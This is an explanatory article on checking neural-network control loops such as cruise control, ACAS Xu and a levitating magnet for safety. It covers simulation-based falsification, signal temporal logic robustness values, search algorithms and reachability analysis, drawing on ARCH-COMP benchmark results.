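# Testing control loops with neural-network controllers by simulation: falsification, its coverage limits, and reachability analysis

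## What is a neural-network control loop, and what does it mean for it to be unsafe?

A control loop steers a physical system, called the plant, by repeatedly measuring it, computing a correction and applying that correction. Cruise control in a car works this way, as does the regulator that holds the pressure steady in a power station's steam condenser. Sensors send measurements from the plant to the controller, the device that computes the corrections, and actuators such as brakes and valves apply its commands to the plant. Traditionally, the controller follows a rule written by an engineer. Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, for example, combines the present error with its accumulated total and its rate of change, while model predictive control (MPC) forecasts the plant's motion over a short horizon and picks the command with the best forecast.

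In a neural-network control loop, a trained network replaces that rule. Some networks learn by copying another controller's recorded commands (behaviour cloning), and others learn by trial and error in a simulator, guided by a reward (reinforcement learning). Song, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI*, used reinforcement learning to build controllers for cars, a steam condenser, a wind turbine, a chemical reactor and a landing rocket, among other systems. Training sets the network's many weights, and an engineer cannot tell from them how the plant will behave. The two main ways to find out are falsification, which searches simulations for a run that goes wrong, and reachability analysis, which tries to prove that no run from a set of starting conditions can go wrong.

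### The loop as a pair of equations

A short list of numbers, the state x, describes the plant at any moment. A differential equation describes how the state changes:

x'(t) = f(x(t), u(t))

Here x'(t) is the rate of change of the state, u(t) is the command from the controller, and f stands for the physics. A digital controller does not read its sensors continuously. It takes a sample every T seconds, the network N turns the sample into a command, and the actuator holds that command until the next sample:

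u(t) = N(x(kT)) for kT ≤ t < (k+1)T, with k = 0, 1, 2, …

This arrangement is called sample-and-hold control. The plant and controller together form the closed loop, in which each command changes the plant's state and therefore the network's next input.

The hold can change whether a loop meets its safety requirement. ARCH-COMP is a yearly friendly competition of tools that test and verify such systems, and *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools performed on twelve neural-network benchmarks. One tool, immrax, models the network as if it reacted continuously, without sampling. On a pendulum that must swing into a permitted range of angles within half a second, the other three tools proved that the sampled loop meets the requirement, while immrax produced a run of the continuous loop that violates it. The network and the pendulum were the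 same, and only the timing of the commands differed.

### Two cars and a braking manoeuvre

The cruise control benchmark from the same competition is small enough to follow by hand. A lead car drives ahead of a second car, the ego car, and a network controls the ego car's acceleration. The state holds six numbers: the position, speed and acceleration of each car. The same equations govern both cars:

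position' = speed

speed' = acceleration

acceleration' = −2 · acceleration + 2 · command − 0.0001 · speed²

The last term is air drag. The factors of 2 make the car's acceleration lag behind the command. In one control period T (0.1 seconds), it covers only about 18 per cent of the way to a new command. The network has five layers of 20 neurons each. Its inputs are the set speed (30 metres per second), the desired time gap to the car ahead (1.4 seconds), the ego car's speed, the distance between the cars and their relative speed. Its single output is the acceleration command.

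At time zero the lead car suddenly starts to brake, with a constant command of −2. The benchmark does not fix one starting state but gives ranges:

| Quantity at time zero | Range |
|---|---|
| Lead car's position | 90 to 110 |
| Lead car's speed | 32 to 32.2 |
| Ego car's position | 10 to 11 |
| Ego car's speed | 30 to 30.2 |
| Both accelerations | 0 |

For the next 5 seconds, or 50 control periods, the distance between the cars must never fall below 10 + 1.4 · v, where v is the ego car's current speed. This is a specification, a precise statement that every run must satisfy. The loop is unsafe if even one run from the permitted starting states violates it. A run can violate this specification without a crash, since the required distance at 30 metres per second is 52 metres.

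The initial safety margin is smallest when the lead car starts at 90 metres and the ego car at 11, a gap of 79 metres, with the ego car at its highest starting speed of 30.2 m/s. The required distance is then 10 + 1.4 · 30.2 = 52.28 metres, which leaves a margin of 26.72 metres. Rough integration of the equations shows that an ego car that held its speed would still have about 15 metres of margin after 5 seconds, but would lose the rest within another two. A network that responded to the lead car's braking with a steady command of +1 would let the gap fall below the required distance just before the 5 seconds were up. The benchmark is therefore easy, and a proof of safety for it covers only those 5 seconds.

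### Why the network cannot be judged by itself

*Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two tasks. Open-loop verification treats the network alone, as a function from inputs to outputs, and checks whether its outputs have some property for a given set of inputs. Closed-loop verification checks whether the plant, controlled by the network, reaches its goal and stays out of unsafe regions. A separate yearly competition, VNN-COMP, deals with open-loop properties.

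For the cruise controller, an open-loop property might be that the command is negative whenever the gap is under 60 metres and the lead car is slower. An engineer could prove this for every such input and the car could still be unsafe, because a network that brakes far too gently also has the property. Whether a given command is strong enough depends on the lag in the car's response, both speeds and all the commands that follow. A network can also fail an open-loop check without endangering the car, if it gives absurd outputs only for inputs that the closed loop never produces. Methods built for networks alone cannot show whether the closed loop is safe. *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and Alur, 2018) points out that they work with piecewise-linear constraints, which do not capture the nonlinear motion of a plant.

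ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, shows how wide the gap can be. It issues turn advisories, and its developers compressed its very large rule table into 45 neural networks. Researchers then spent years verifying open-loop properties of these networks, for example that they command a turn if an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the closed loop instead. Even assuming perfect sensors, instant obedience to each advisory and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, they found near mid-air collisions, usually in less than a minute of computing. In one of them, the ownship (the aircraft under the system's control) was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system commanded a turn back into it.

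Feedback also changes how much a small error matters. If the cruise controller's command is too high by 0.1 throughout the 5 seconds and its later outputs don't compensate, the ego car ends up about 1 metre further forward and nearly half a metre per second faster, which together reduce the margin by 1.7 metres. In a well-behaved loop, the later commands do compensate, because the network receives a smaller gap as input and commands harder braking.

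That correction can fail, however. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) studies networks that learn only from recordings of an expert controller, without knowledge of the plant's equations. It considers plants in which the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, both without control and under the expert. For some of these plants, it proves that every smooth, deterministic imitator makes errors in operation that exceed its error on the recordings by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. This happens because the recordings can fit two different plants, and an imitator that copies the expert closely enough will destabilise one of them. In the paper's simulation of such a plant, a controller that did nothing ended up with smaller errors than every learned one.

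The theorem is about worst cases, and Simchowitz and colleagues also found ways around it, such as using more varied demonstrations or networks that output several commands at a time. But it shows that a network can closely match a safe controller on its training data and still be unsafe.

### One run, all runs and three verdicts

A simulation computes what the closed loop does from one starting state. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) defines the record of a simulation, here called a trajectory, as a sequence of times, states and inputs in which the simulator computes each state from the one before. To simulate the cruise control benchmark, a tester picks a value from each range in the table, evaluates the network, moves both cars forward by 0.1 seconds under the resulting command, and repeats this 50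 times. The lead car always brakes in the same way, so the starting state determines the whole trajectory. In the cruise control model of Song and colleagues, by contrast, the lead car's acceleration is an outside input that can vary over time, and a tester may choose the entire signal.

A counterexample is a starting state or input signal whose trajectory violates the specification. Falsification is the search for one, usually guided by a number that measures how close each run came to a violation.

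To prove that a control loop is safe, reachability analysis tracks the reachable set instead of a single state. At time t, this set contains every state the closed loop can be in from any permitted start. If no state in the set violates the specification at any time during the 5 seconds, then no trajectory does. Tools can rarely compute the reachable set exactly, so they compute an over-approximation, a possibly larger set that is certain to contain it. Reachability analysis is sound, meaning that it never declares an unsafe model safe, because the over-approximation includes every reachable state.

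The competition's tools return one of three verdicts. "Verified" means the over-approximation satisfies the specification throughout, and therefore every trajectory does. "Falsified" means the tool has a counterexample. "Unknown" means it has neither a proof nor a counterexample. All four tools in the 2026 competition verified the cruise control benchmark, taking between 0.12 and 3.2 seconds, though immrax verified its continuous version of the loop.

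A result of "unknown" means that the tool's computation could not determine whether the loop is safe. In one benchmark, a docking spacecraft must stay below a speed limit that depends on its distance from another craft. Simulations look stable, but the over-approximation computed by the tool CORA grows so fast that it soon includes violations, whether or not any real trajectory reaches them. No tool settled that benchmark in 2026. For a double pendulum, CORA returned "unknown", while CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved the same loop safe after splitting the set of starting states into smaller pieces.

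An ordinary simulator rounds its numbers and advances in small time steps, so a very narrow violation could be a numerical artefact rather than a real falsification. Sasaki and colleagues report that CORA therefore recomputes a violating run with reachability analysis before counting it as a counterexample.

### Refuting is easier than proving

One bad trajectory is enough to show that a model is unsafe, even if every trajectory tested from other starting points is safe. The 2026 competition includes a simple airplane model with twelve state variables and a network trained by behaviour cloning. JuliaReach started it from the highest permitted value of every variable, and the airplane left its allowed region within seven control periods, or 0.7 seconds.

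Safe trajectories cannot by themselves prove that the loop is safe, because the starting ranges of the cruise control benchmark contain infinitely many states. A grid with ten values in each of the four ranges takes 10,000 simulations and still leaves more than 2 metres between neighbouring positions of the lead car. Starts that lie close together usually lead to similar trajectories, but a guarantee requires a bound on how far neighbouring trajectories can drift apart. That bound has to come from the equations of the plant and the network, because more simulations only add more points. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) notes that a tester who sees only inputs and outputs may need a prohibitively large, possibly infinite, number of samples to prove that failures are absent.

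A control loop can be unsafe even if more than a million random simulations of it show no failure. Bak and Tran had already found collisions in the ACAS Xu loop when they ran 100 batches of 1.5 million uniformly random simulations for each of two kinds of encounter. When both aircraft flew at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 collisions on average. When the aircraft started at different altitudes and closed vertically, the average was 0.07, or seven collisions in 150 million runs. At least 93 of those 100 batches therefore contained no collisions, and a team that had run only one of them would have seen no sign that the system was unsafe.

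Whether a finite run can refute a requirement depends on the kind of requirement. Corso and colleagues distinguish safety properties, which require that a bad event never happens, from liveness properties, which require that a good event eventually happens. A finite run can refute a safety property but not a liveness property, since the good event might still happen later. Engineers avoid this problem by setting deadlines. If a cart must reach its target within 5 seconds, any run in which it hasn't arrived by then is a counterexample.

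### From engine controllers to learned ones

Researchers were searching for counterexamples in these loops before the loops used neural networks. Around 2011 Annapureddy, Liu and colleagues presented S-TaLiRo, a toolbox that runs randomised searches on models in Simulink, the graphical modelling environment that much of industry uses to develop control software. *Verification of automotive control applications using S-TaLiRo* (Fainekos, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2012) showed that the toolbox could express typical automotive requirements and find violations of them. Toyota engineers then published a model of an engine's fuel controller as a challenge to researchers. In *Powertrain Control Verification Benchmark*, Jin, Deshmukh and colleagues judged that falsification by simulation was the best anyone could then do with the most detailed version of the model, because most formal proof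 tools could not handle its delays, lookup tables and nonlinear physics.

Learned components entered the field in about 2017. Dreossi and colleagues described their work of that year as the first to falsify closed-loop systems with machine-learning parts. Their example was an emergency braking system in which a neural network recognised obstacles in camera images, but the controller was conventional. *Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component* (Yaghoubi and Fainekos, 2018) searched for failures in loops with neural controllers. It reported that industry had not adopted such controllers for safety-critical systems, mainly because the controllers were hard to test and verify. Ivanov and colleagues published their method for proving closed-loop safety in the same year, and the ARCH-COMP competition added a category for neural-network control in 2019. By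 2025, Yusuf and Gaaloul wrote in *Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* that deep networks were replacing traditional controllers. The networks in the competition have still stayed small, and in 2026 none had more than a thousand neurons.

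## How is a safety requirement turned into a number that a search can lower?

In a simulation of the cruise control benchmark, the car either keeps the required distance or does not. This yes-or-no result is enough to recognise a counterexample but is little help in finding one, because a run with 25 metres to spare and a run with half a metre to spare both count as safe, even though the second came much closer to failing. Falsification tools therefore replace the yes-or-no result with a margin, which they compute from the requirement by fixed rules.

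### Writing the requirement down

The rules need a requirement in a formal language. Most tools use signal temporal logic (STL), which Maler and Nickovic introduced in 2004. Its basic parts are predicates, inequalities of the form f(x) > 0 about the signals at one moment. The predicate for cruise control is

gap − 10 − 1.4 · v > 0

where v is the ego car's speed. A short grammar builds larger formulas from predicates:

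φ ::= f(x) > 0 | not φ | φ and φ | φ until[a,b] φ

Here φ is any formula, the bars separate alternatives, and [a,b] is a time window measured from the current moment. The formula "φ1 until[a,b] φ2" holds if φ2 is true at some moment in the window and φ1 holds up to then.

The other operators are abbreviations. "Eventually[a,b] φ" is short for "true until[a,b] φ", and "always[a,b] φ" means that "not φ" never occurs in the window. An implication, φ1 → φ2, is short for "(not φ1) or φ2". The whole cruise control requirement becomes

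always[0,5] (gap − 10 − 1.4 · v > 0)

### The robustness rules

In 2009 Fainekos and Pappas, in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, proposed giving formulas a numerical value instead of true or false. They worked with metric temporal logic, a close relative of STL. Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, developed several such measures of how far a trajectory is from satisfying or violating a property. The standard version, the robustness value ρ(φ, t), follows the structure of the formula:

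| Formula | Robustness value at time t |
|---|---|
| f(x) > 0 | f(x(t)) |
| not φ | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ1 and φ2 | the smaller of ρ(φ1, t) and ρ(φ2, t) |
| φ1 or φ2 | the larger of ρ(φ1, t) and ρ(φ2, t) |
| always[a,b] φ | the smallest ρ(φ, t′) for t′ between t + a and t + b |
| eventually[a,b] φ | the largest ρ(φ, t′) for t′ between t + a and t + b |
| φ1 until[a,b] φ2 | for each t′ between t + a and t + b, take the smaller of ρ(φ2, t′) and the lowest ρ(φ1, t″) for t″ from t to t′; the result is the largest of these |

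A trajectory satisfies the formula if the value is positive and violates it if the value is negative. If the value is zero, the trajectory may do either. *GradSTL* (2025) credits the proof to Maler and Nickovic. The proof is by induction on the formula, since the claim is true of a predicate by definition and every rule preserves it. For example, the smaller of two numbers is positive only if both are.

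Suppose the cruise control margin is 26.7, 9, −1.2 and 4 metres at four successive samples (the numbers are invented). "Always" takes the smallest value, so the requirement's robustness value is −1.2 and the run is a counterexample that misses the required distance by 1.2 metres. "Eventually" takes the largest, 26.7. Operators can also be nested, as in the weaker requirement that, at each of the first three samples, the margin is positive either then or one sample later. The inner "eventually" gives 26.7, 9 and 4, and the outer "always" takes the smallest of these, so the same run passes with a robustness value of 4.

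Definitions of "until" differ on whether the first condition must still hold at the sample where the second is first met. Suppose the margin must stay positive until the ego car has slowed to below 25 metres per second, and 25 − v takes the values −5.2, −3, 1 and 3 at the same samples. The car is first slow enough at the third sample, where the margin is negative. The rule in the table requires the margin to be positive at that sample too, so the robustness value is −1.2. Some definitions require the margin to be positive only before that sample, which gives +1. On sampled data, this difference can decide whether a run counts as a failure.

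Sampling can also mislead because the margin may have dipped lower between two samples. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition's falsification category, in which an independent checker re-evaluates the counterexamples that the tools submit. The checker could not confirm some from FalCAuN, which discretises the signals and misses what happens between the observed points.

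The standard value also ignores how early or late something happens. If a margin must reach 20 metres within 5 seconds, a run that peaks at 26.7 metres after one second scores the same as one that peaks there just before the deadline. *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2015) describes the standard value as a "vertical margin" and adds averaged versions of the temporal operators to take time into account.

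### The requirement on the levitating magnet

One of the competition's neural benchmarks is a magnet that hovers at a height set by a reference signal, Ref. A neural network controls the magnet's position, Pos. When the reference jumps, the magnet needs a moment to follow, so a requirement that the error always be small would fail at once. The competition uses this formula instead:

always[1,37] ( |Pos − Ref| > 0.005 + 0.03 · |Ref| → eventually[0,2] always[0,1] |Pos − Ref| < 0.005 + 0.03 · |Ref| )

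In words, if the magnet is outside its tolerance band at any time between seconds 1 and 37, it must begin a full second inside the band within the next 2 seconds. The last check can run until second 40 (37 + 2 + 1), when the simulation ends. The reference lies between 1 and 3, so the tolerance lies between 0.035 and 0.095. The competition also has a variant with 0.04 in place of 0.03. The wider band makes the requirement easier to meet and so harder to falsify.

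Suppose the reference jumps from 1 to 3 at second 10 and stays there, and the magnet is 0.11 away from it at second 12, then drifts steadily into the tolerance band. The best one-second stretch that the requirement allows begins at second 12. The error is largest at the start of that stretch, where it exceeds the tolerance by 0.015. If the magnet stays within tolerance for the rest of the run, the robustness value is −0.015. The initial error of 2 doesn't affect the result, because the formula permits large errors for a while.

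### Falsification as minimisation

With a robustness value for every run, the search for a counterexample becomes an optimisation problem:

minimise ρ(φ, M(x0, u), 0) over all permitted starting states x0 and input signals u

M(x0, u) is the trajectory that the simulator produces from starting state x0 and input u. The search picks x0 and u, simulates the loop, computes the robustness value of the trajectory and uses that value to pick the next x0 and u. It can stop at the first negative value, because it only has to find a violation, not the lowest possible value.

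*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) illustrates this with a standard benchmark, a car with an automatic transmission that must not exceed a speed of 120 in the first 20 seconds. The robustness value is 120 minus the highest speed in those 20 seconds. In one run, the driver gives full throttle early on and then lets go. The speed peaks at about 119.6 within the window and passes 120 shortly after it, so the value is +0.42 and the run satisfies the requirement. A yes-or-no verdict would not distinguish this run from one in which the car stays parked. With full throttle throughout, the value is −0.21, so the run violates the requirement.

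### Turning a signal into a list of numbers

An input signal has a value at every instant, but an optimiser can only adjust a finite list of numbers. The tester therefore picks an input parameterisation, a rule that turns a short list of numbers into a full signal. Usually the numbers are the signal's values at a few moments, called control points, and the rule fills in the rest. It may hold each value until the next control point, which gives a stepped signal, or join the points with straight lines or smooth curves. In the transmission example, seven control points describe the throttle and three describe the brake, so each candidate is a list of ten numbers.

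A benchmark with five cars driving in a line shows how quickly the list grows. The tester controls the throttle and brake of the leading car for 100 seconds, and in one version both signals stay constant within each 5-second segment. Each signal therefore has 20 segments, so a test input consists of 40 numbers. Even if each number could take only two values, there would be 2^40 combinations, about 1.1 trillion, and simulating them all at one per second would take about 35,000 years.

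The other benchmarks vary widely in size. The table uses the fixed input formats that Khandait and colleagues list, together with the cruise control benchmark from the neural-network category:

| System | What the tester chooses | Numbers to search |
|---|---|---|
| F-16 that must avoid the ground | starting roll, pitch and yaw | 3 |
| Levitating magnet (neural controller) | reference position, 3 segments | 3 |
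| Cruise control (neural controller) | starting positions and speeds of two cars | 4 |
| Pacemaker | desired lower heart rate, 5 segments | 5 |
| Steam condenser (neural controller) | one input, 20 segments | 20 |
| Five cars in a line | throttle and brake, 20 segments each | 40 |

The parameterisation also limits which failures a search can find. With three constant segments, the magnet's reference can jump only twice in 40 seconds, so a search cannot find a failure that requires several jumps in quick succession, however long it runs. The competition's second format allows jumps as little as 3 seconds apart, so a signal can contain a dozen. More control points allow more kinds of signal but give the optimiser a larger space to search. The 3-second minimum keeps the test fair, because moving the reference every half second would produce violations that no controller could prevent.

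### Kinks

If the robustness value changed smoothly with the input, a search could simply follow the slope downhill. Minimums and maximums spoil this. Take the four-sample trace again, and suppose that the tester can delay the lead car's braking by k seconds, with k between 0 and 1.3. Each second of delay raises the third margin by 2 metres and lowers the fourth by 3, and the other two stay well clear. The robustness value is then

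ρ(k) = min(−1.2 + 2k, 4 − 3k)

The value rises from −1.2 at k = 0 to 0.88 at k = 1.04, where it has a kink, and then falls to 0.1 at k = 1.3. A search that starts at k = 1.2 and only moves downhill ends at k = 1.3 without finding a counterexample, although every delay below 0.6 seconds produces one. Nested formulas and complicated plants create many such ridges. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues say this is why falsification tools mostly use search methods that need no derivatives.

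Smoothed semantics replace the minimum and maximum with functions that have no kinks. *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (2020) takes this route for the design of controllers, and *GradSTL* defines a differentiable robustness value for use in machine learning. A common substitute for the minimum of a1, …, an is

−(1/κ) · ln(e^(−κ·a1) + … + e^(−κ·an))

where a larger κ brings the result closer to the true minimum. For the trace 26.7, 9, −1.2, 4 it gives −1.21 with κ = 1 and −8.2 with κ = 0.1. The smaller κ has an advantage, because every sample now influences the slope: the third sample has about half the weight, the fourth 29 per cent and the second 18 per cent. With the exact minimum, the third sample would have all of it.

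This kind of smoothing makes the sign unreliable. If the third margin were +1.2 instead of −1.2, the run would be safe, but the formula with κ = 0.1 would still give −7.1. A tester therefore has to check every apparent counterexample with the exact rules. Smoothing also rounds off a ridge but may not remove it. It helps most when the search can compute how the trajectory responds to the input, information that an ordinary simulator doesn't provide. In *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026) address this by learning equations for the plant from a few runs. They use gradients and an approximation of the specification to search for a failing input on those equations, then test that input on the original system.

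### Plateaus

Some signals take only a few values, and small changes to the input then leave the robustness value unchanged. Ernst and Fejlek (2024), in *Exploring Behaviors of Hybrid Systems via the Voronoi Bias over Output Signals*, give the example of the four-gear automatic transmission. The requirement forbids a run that exceeds a speed of 50 in the first 10 seconds, is in first gear at some point in the next 10, and reaches fourth gear in the 10 after that. If the car meets the first and last conditions but its lowest gear in the middle period is third, the robustness value is +1. Slightly more or less throttle leaves it at +1 unless the gear changes. Ernst and Fejlek found that a widely used optimiser, CMA-ES, almost always stopped at once on this requirement because neighbouring inputs all had the same robustness value. Their method instead ignores robustness and searches for runs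 whose outputs differ from those already seen.

The robustness value can also get stuck during a single run. *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a vehicle that must stay below a speed of 10 for 100 time units. A standard monitor tracks the best robustness value that the run can still achieve. The speed breaks the limit at time 20, and the violation is worst at time 30, when the value reaches −5. The monitor stays at −5 from then on, even though the speed drops back below the limit at time 35 and exceeds it again from 40 to 45. This matters to a search that builds its input piece by piece during the run, because after the worst moment it can change the score only by lowering it further.

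Causation monitoring gives each instant its own value, which measures how far the signal at that instant is from contributing to a violation. For the four-sample trace, a standard monitor would report 26.7, 9, −1.2 and −1.2, while the causation values are 26.7, 9, −1.2 and 4. The standard value can always be recovered as the lowest causation value so far. The tool CRLFal, which entered the competition in 2026, uses the causation values as step-by-step rewards for a learning agent that chooses the inputs. Causation monitoring doesn't remove the plateau that the gears create, because a gear that stays the same still produces the same value.

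### Mixed units

The rules for "and" and "or" compare numbers without regard to what they measure. Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, call the result the scale problem. Their example requires that the speed be above 20 whenever the engine turns at more than 4,000 revolutions per minute (rpm). At each moment the robustness value is

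max(4000 − rpm, speed − 20)

and "always" takes the smallest of these over the run. At 2,500 rpm and a speed of 60, the two terms are 1,500 and 40, and the maximum is 1,500. If the speed drops to 25, which brings the car much closer to a violation, the maximum is still 1,500. The engine term masks the speed term until the engine is very close to its threshold. Measuring the engine in revolutions per hour would make the masking 60 times worse, though the car and the requirement would be the same. Dividing each signal by its typical range would bring the numbers closer together, but the maximum would still pass on only one of them at a time.

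Masking can prevent a search from finding a counterexample that it would otherwise have a fair chance of finding. Ernst and Fejlek ran CMA-ES from 50 random starting inputs on a requirement about engine speed alone, and 12 of the runs found a counterexample within 2,500 simulations. They then used "and" to add a condition on vehicle speed to the requirement. The earlier counterexamples also violated the combined requirement, but none of the 50 runs found one.

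The tool ForeSee avoids the comparison by using QB-robustness, a measure that combines numerical robustness with true-or-false evaluation. ForeSee selects one part of the formula to measure numerically and only checks whether the other parts hold. For an "or", the value is infinite if an unselected part is true and otherwise equals the robustness of the selected part. The sign remains reliable, so a negative value still means a violation.

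The choice of part strongly affects how well the value guides the search. In the engine example, if ForeSee selected the speed condition, the value would be infinite until the engine exceeded 4,000 rpm, so it could not guide the search up to that point. If ForeSee selects the engine condition, the value is the smallest 4000 − rpm over the moments when the speed is 20 or less. A car that starts from rest is within that speed limit at first, so the search can lower the value by raising the engine speed while the car is still slow. The better choice is not known in advance, so ForeSee tries different ones during the search and favours those that make progress.

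Zhang and colleagues had used a similar idea for requirements with a single "and" or "or" inside an "always", and their results hardly changed when they used different units. Neither method helps much when a violation requires several hard-to-meet conditions to hold at once. For example, in the gear requirement, QB-robustness stays infinite until the car meets both of the conditions that ForeSee did not select.

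## How does a search choose the next simulation when it sees only inputs and outputs?

A black-box search treats the control loop as a function that maps a list of numbers to a trajectory with a robustness value. It has no access to anything inside the simulator, including the neural network. Search algorithms differ mainly in how they use past runs to choose the next list.

### Random sampling as the baseline

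Uniform random sampling does not use past runs. It draws each number independently from its permitted range, simulates the loop and stops at the first violation. Because it uses only the sign of the robustness value, plateaus and mixed units do not affect it. If a fraction p of all inputs violates the requirement, random sampling needs 1/p simulations on average to find a violation, and the probability that n simulations all miss is (1 − p)^n. For 1,500 simulations, that probability is negligible if p is one in 20, 37 per cent if p is one in 1,500 and 99.85 per cent if p is one in a million.

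The ARCH-COMP falsification category gives each tool ten runs per requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations per run. Khandait and colleagues report the 2026 results, which include these four requirements for the automatic transmission:

- **Speed limit:** the speed stays below 120 for 20 seconds.
- **Engine limit:** the engine stays below 4,750 rpm for 10 seconds.
- **First gear:** whenever the car shifts into first gear during the first 30 seconds, it stays there for 2.5 seconds.
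- **Low revs:** if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 seconds, the speed stays below 50 for the first 8 seconds.

Throttle and brake were constant within each 5-second segment. Each table entry is the mean number of simulations per successful run, with the number of successful runs in brackets if there were fewer than ten.

| Tool | Search method | Speed limit | Engine limit | First gear | Low revs |
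|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | independent draws | none | 18.8 | 20.5 | 472.2 |
| ATheNA | simulated annealing with hints | none | 83.4 | 85.9 | 293.6 (9) |
| ConBO-LS | Bayesian optimisation | 1,131.7 (5) | 13.7 | 10.1 | 782.2 (6) |
| ARIsTEO | linear surrogate | none | 22.2 | 13.5 | 981.8 (4) |
| FlexiFal | decision-tree surrogate | no result | 64.0 | 77.5 | 265.0 |
| ForeSee | tree search | 472.6 (8) | 52.4 (7) | 34.0 | 252.4 |
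| CRLFal | reinforcement learning | 30.7 | 20.7 | 40.7 | 53.3 |
| GLLMPro | language model | 1 | 1 | 36.4 | 316.7 (9) |

Small differences between the averages in the table could be due to chance. The number of random draws until the first success has a standard deviation about as large as its mean, so an average over ten runs is uncertain by about a third. So ARIsTEO's average of 13.5 on the first-gear requirement is hard to distinguish from random sampling's 20.5. But random sampling clearly beat several optimisers on the engine and first-gear requirements.

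In 15,000 random draws, none violated the speed limit, although full throttle without braking does. Four throttle values and four brake values govern the first 20 seconds. If a violation needed each of them to lie within 5 per cent of its extreme (an invented figure), a random draw would succeed about once in 26 billion attempts. Picking one of the two bounds at random at each control point, as Kötz and colleagues do for their first inputs, fixes this. It gives full throttle and no brake once in 256 attempts on average, so a run of 1,500 would almost certainly find the violation. Las Vegas tree search, one of the algorithms that Corso and colleagues survey, also favours extreme values, and it divides time no more finely than it needs to. Favouring extremes doesn't help when a failure needs a moderate input. To violate the low-revs requirement, the driver has to gain speed without revving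 the engine, and the hint that ATheNA's developers wrote for this requirement favours an average throttle near 45 per cent.

### Simulated annealing and CMA-ES

Simulated annealing assumes that similar inputs have similar robustness values. It keeps one current input x and proposes a random change to it, x′. If x′ violates the requirement, the search stops. Otherwise it moves to x′ with probability

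min(1, exp(−β · (ρ(x′) − ρ(x))))

where ρ is the robustness value. The search always accepts an improvement. With β = 1 it accepts a change that worsens the value by 2 about 13.5 per cent of the time, and with β = 5 almost never. A low β early in the run lets the search climb out of a dead end, such as the one at a braking delay of 1.3 seconds in the earlier example, and raising β later makes it settle.

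On a plateau, ρ(x′) equals ρ(x), so the search accepts every move and wanders at random. The rule also depends on units, because a worsening of 2 metres becomes 200 if the margin is in centimetres. Finally, proposals may fall outside the permitted ranges. Corso and colleagues describe a remedy called hit-and-run, which picks a random direction, calculates how far the search can go before an input reaches its bound, and picks a point within that distance.

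ATheNA combines annealing with knowledge of the plant. It minimises a weighted average of the robustness value and a second score, which its developers wrote for each requirement after reverse-engineering the benchmark. For the speed limit, the second score rewards high throttle and low brake. All ten runs still failed to find a violation, so guiding the search in the right direction isn't enough if it moves towards the extremes too slowly.

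The covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES) keeps a bell-shaped probability distribution over inputs instead of a single point. In each generation it draws a batch of inputs, simulates them and ranks them by robustness. It then moves the distribution's centre towards the best inputs and stretches the distribution along directions that have brought progress. Because it uses only the ranking, measuring robustness in centimetres instead of metres doesn't affect the search. It still can't make progress when the inputs tie, as Ernst and Fejlek's gear example showed. Learning the distribution's shape also takes more simulations as the number of inputs grows, because the covariance matrix that describes it gets larger, reaching 820 distinct entries for 40 inputs.

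A search guided by the robustness value can even do worse than random sampling. In *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yamagata, Liu and colleagues tested several search methods on seven requirements for Toyota's engine model, with 20 runs of up to 200 simulations each. Random sampling had the highest or joint highest success rate on six of the requirements. On one requirement about leaving the engine's power mode, random sampling succeeded in 75 per cent of runs and annealing in 15 per cent.

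### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation uses all past runs to predict the robustness value of inputs that it hasn't tried. Its usual model, a Gaussian process, gives each prediction as a mean m(x) and a standard deviation s(x):

m(x) = k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ r

s(x)² = k(x,x) − k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ k(x)

Here r lists the robustness values seen so far, K contains the assumed covariance between every pair of simulated inputs, and k(x) contains the covariance between x and each simulated input. The covariance decreases with the distance between inputs.

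Suppose the model initially predicts 0 with a standard deviation of 10 everywhere, and the first run gives 10. For a nearby untried input whose correlation with that run is 0.8, the prediction becomes 8 with a standard deviation of 6. For a distant input with a correlation of 0.1, it becomes 1 with a standard deviation of 9.95. Under one common rule, the search next simulates the input with the lowest m(x) − 2s(x), the predicted mean minus two standard deviations. This is −4 for the nearby input and −18.9 for the distant one, so the search explores far from the first run. Later, it concentrates where the predicted mean is low.

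The method assumes that the robustness value varies smoothly, so a gear change that makes the value jump violates this assumption. The method also scales badly. After 1,500 runs, K has 2.25 million entries, and the computation needed to invert it grows with the cube of the number of runs. Corso and colleagues describe two remedies, which are fitting separate local models in promising regions and randomly projecting a long input list onto a shorter one.

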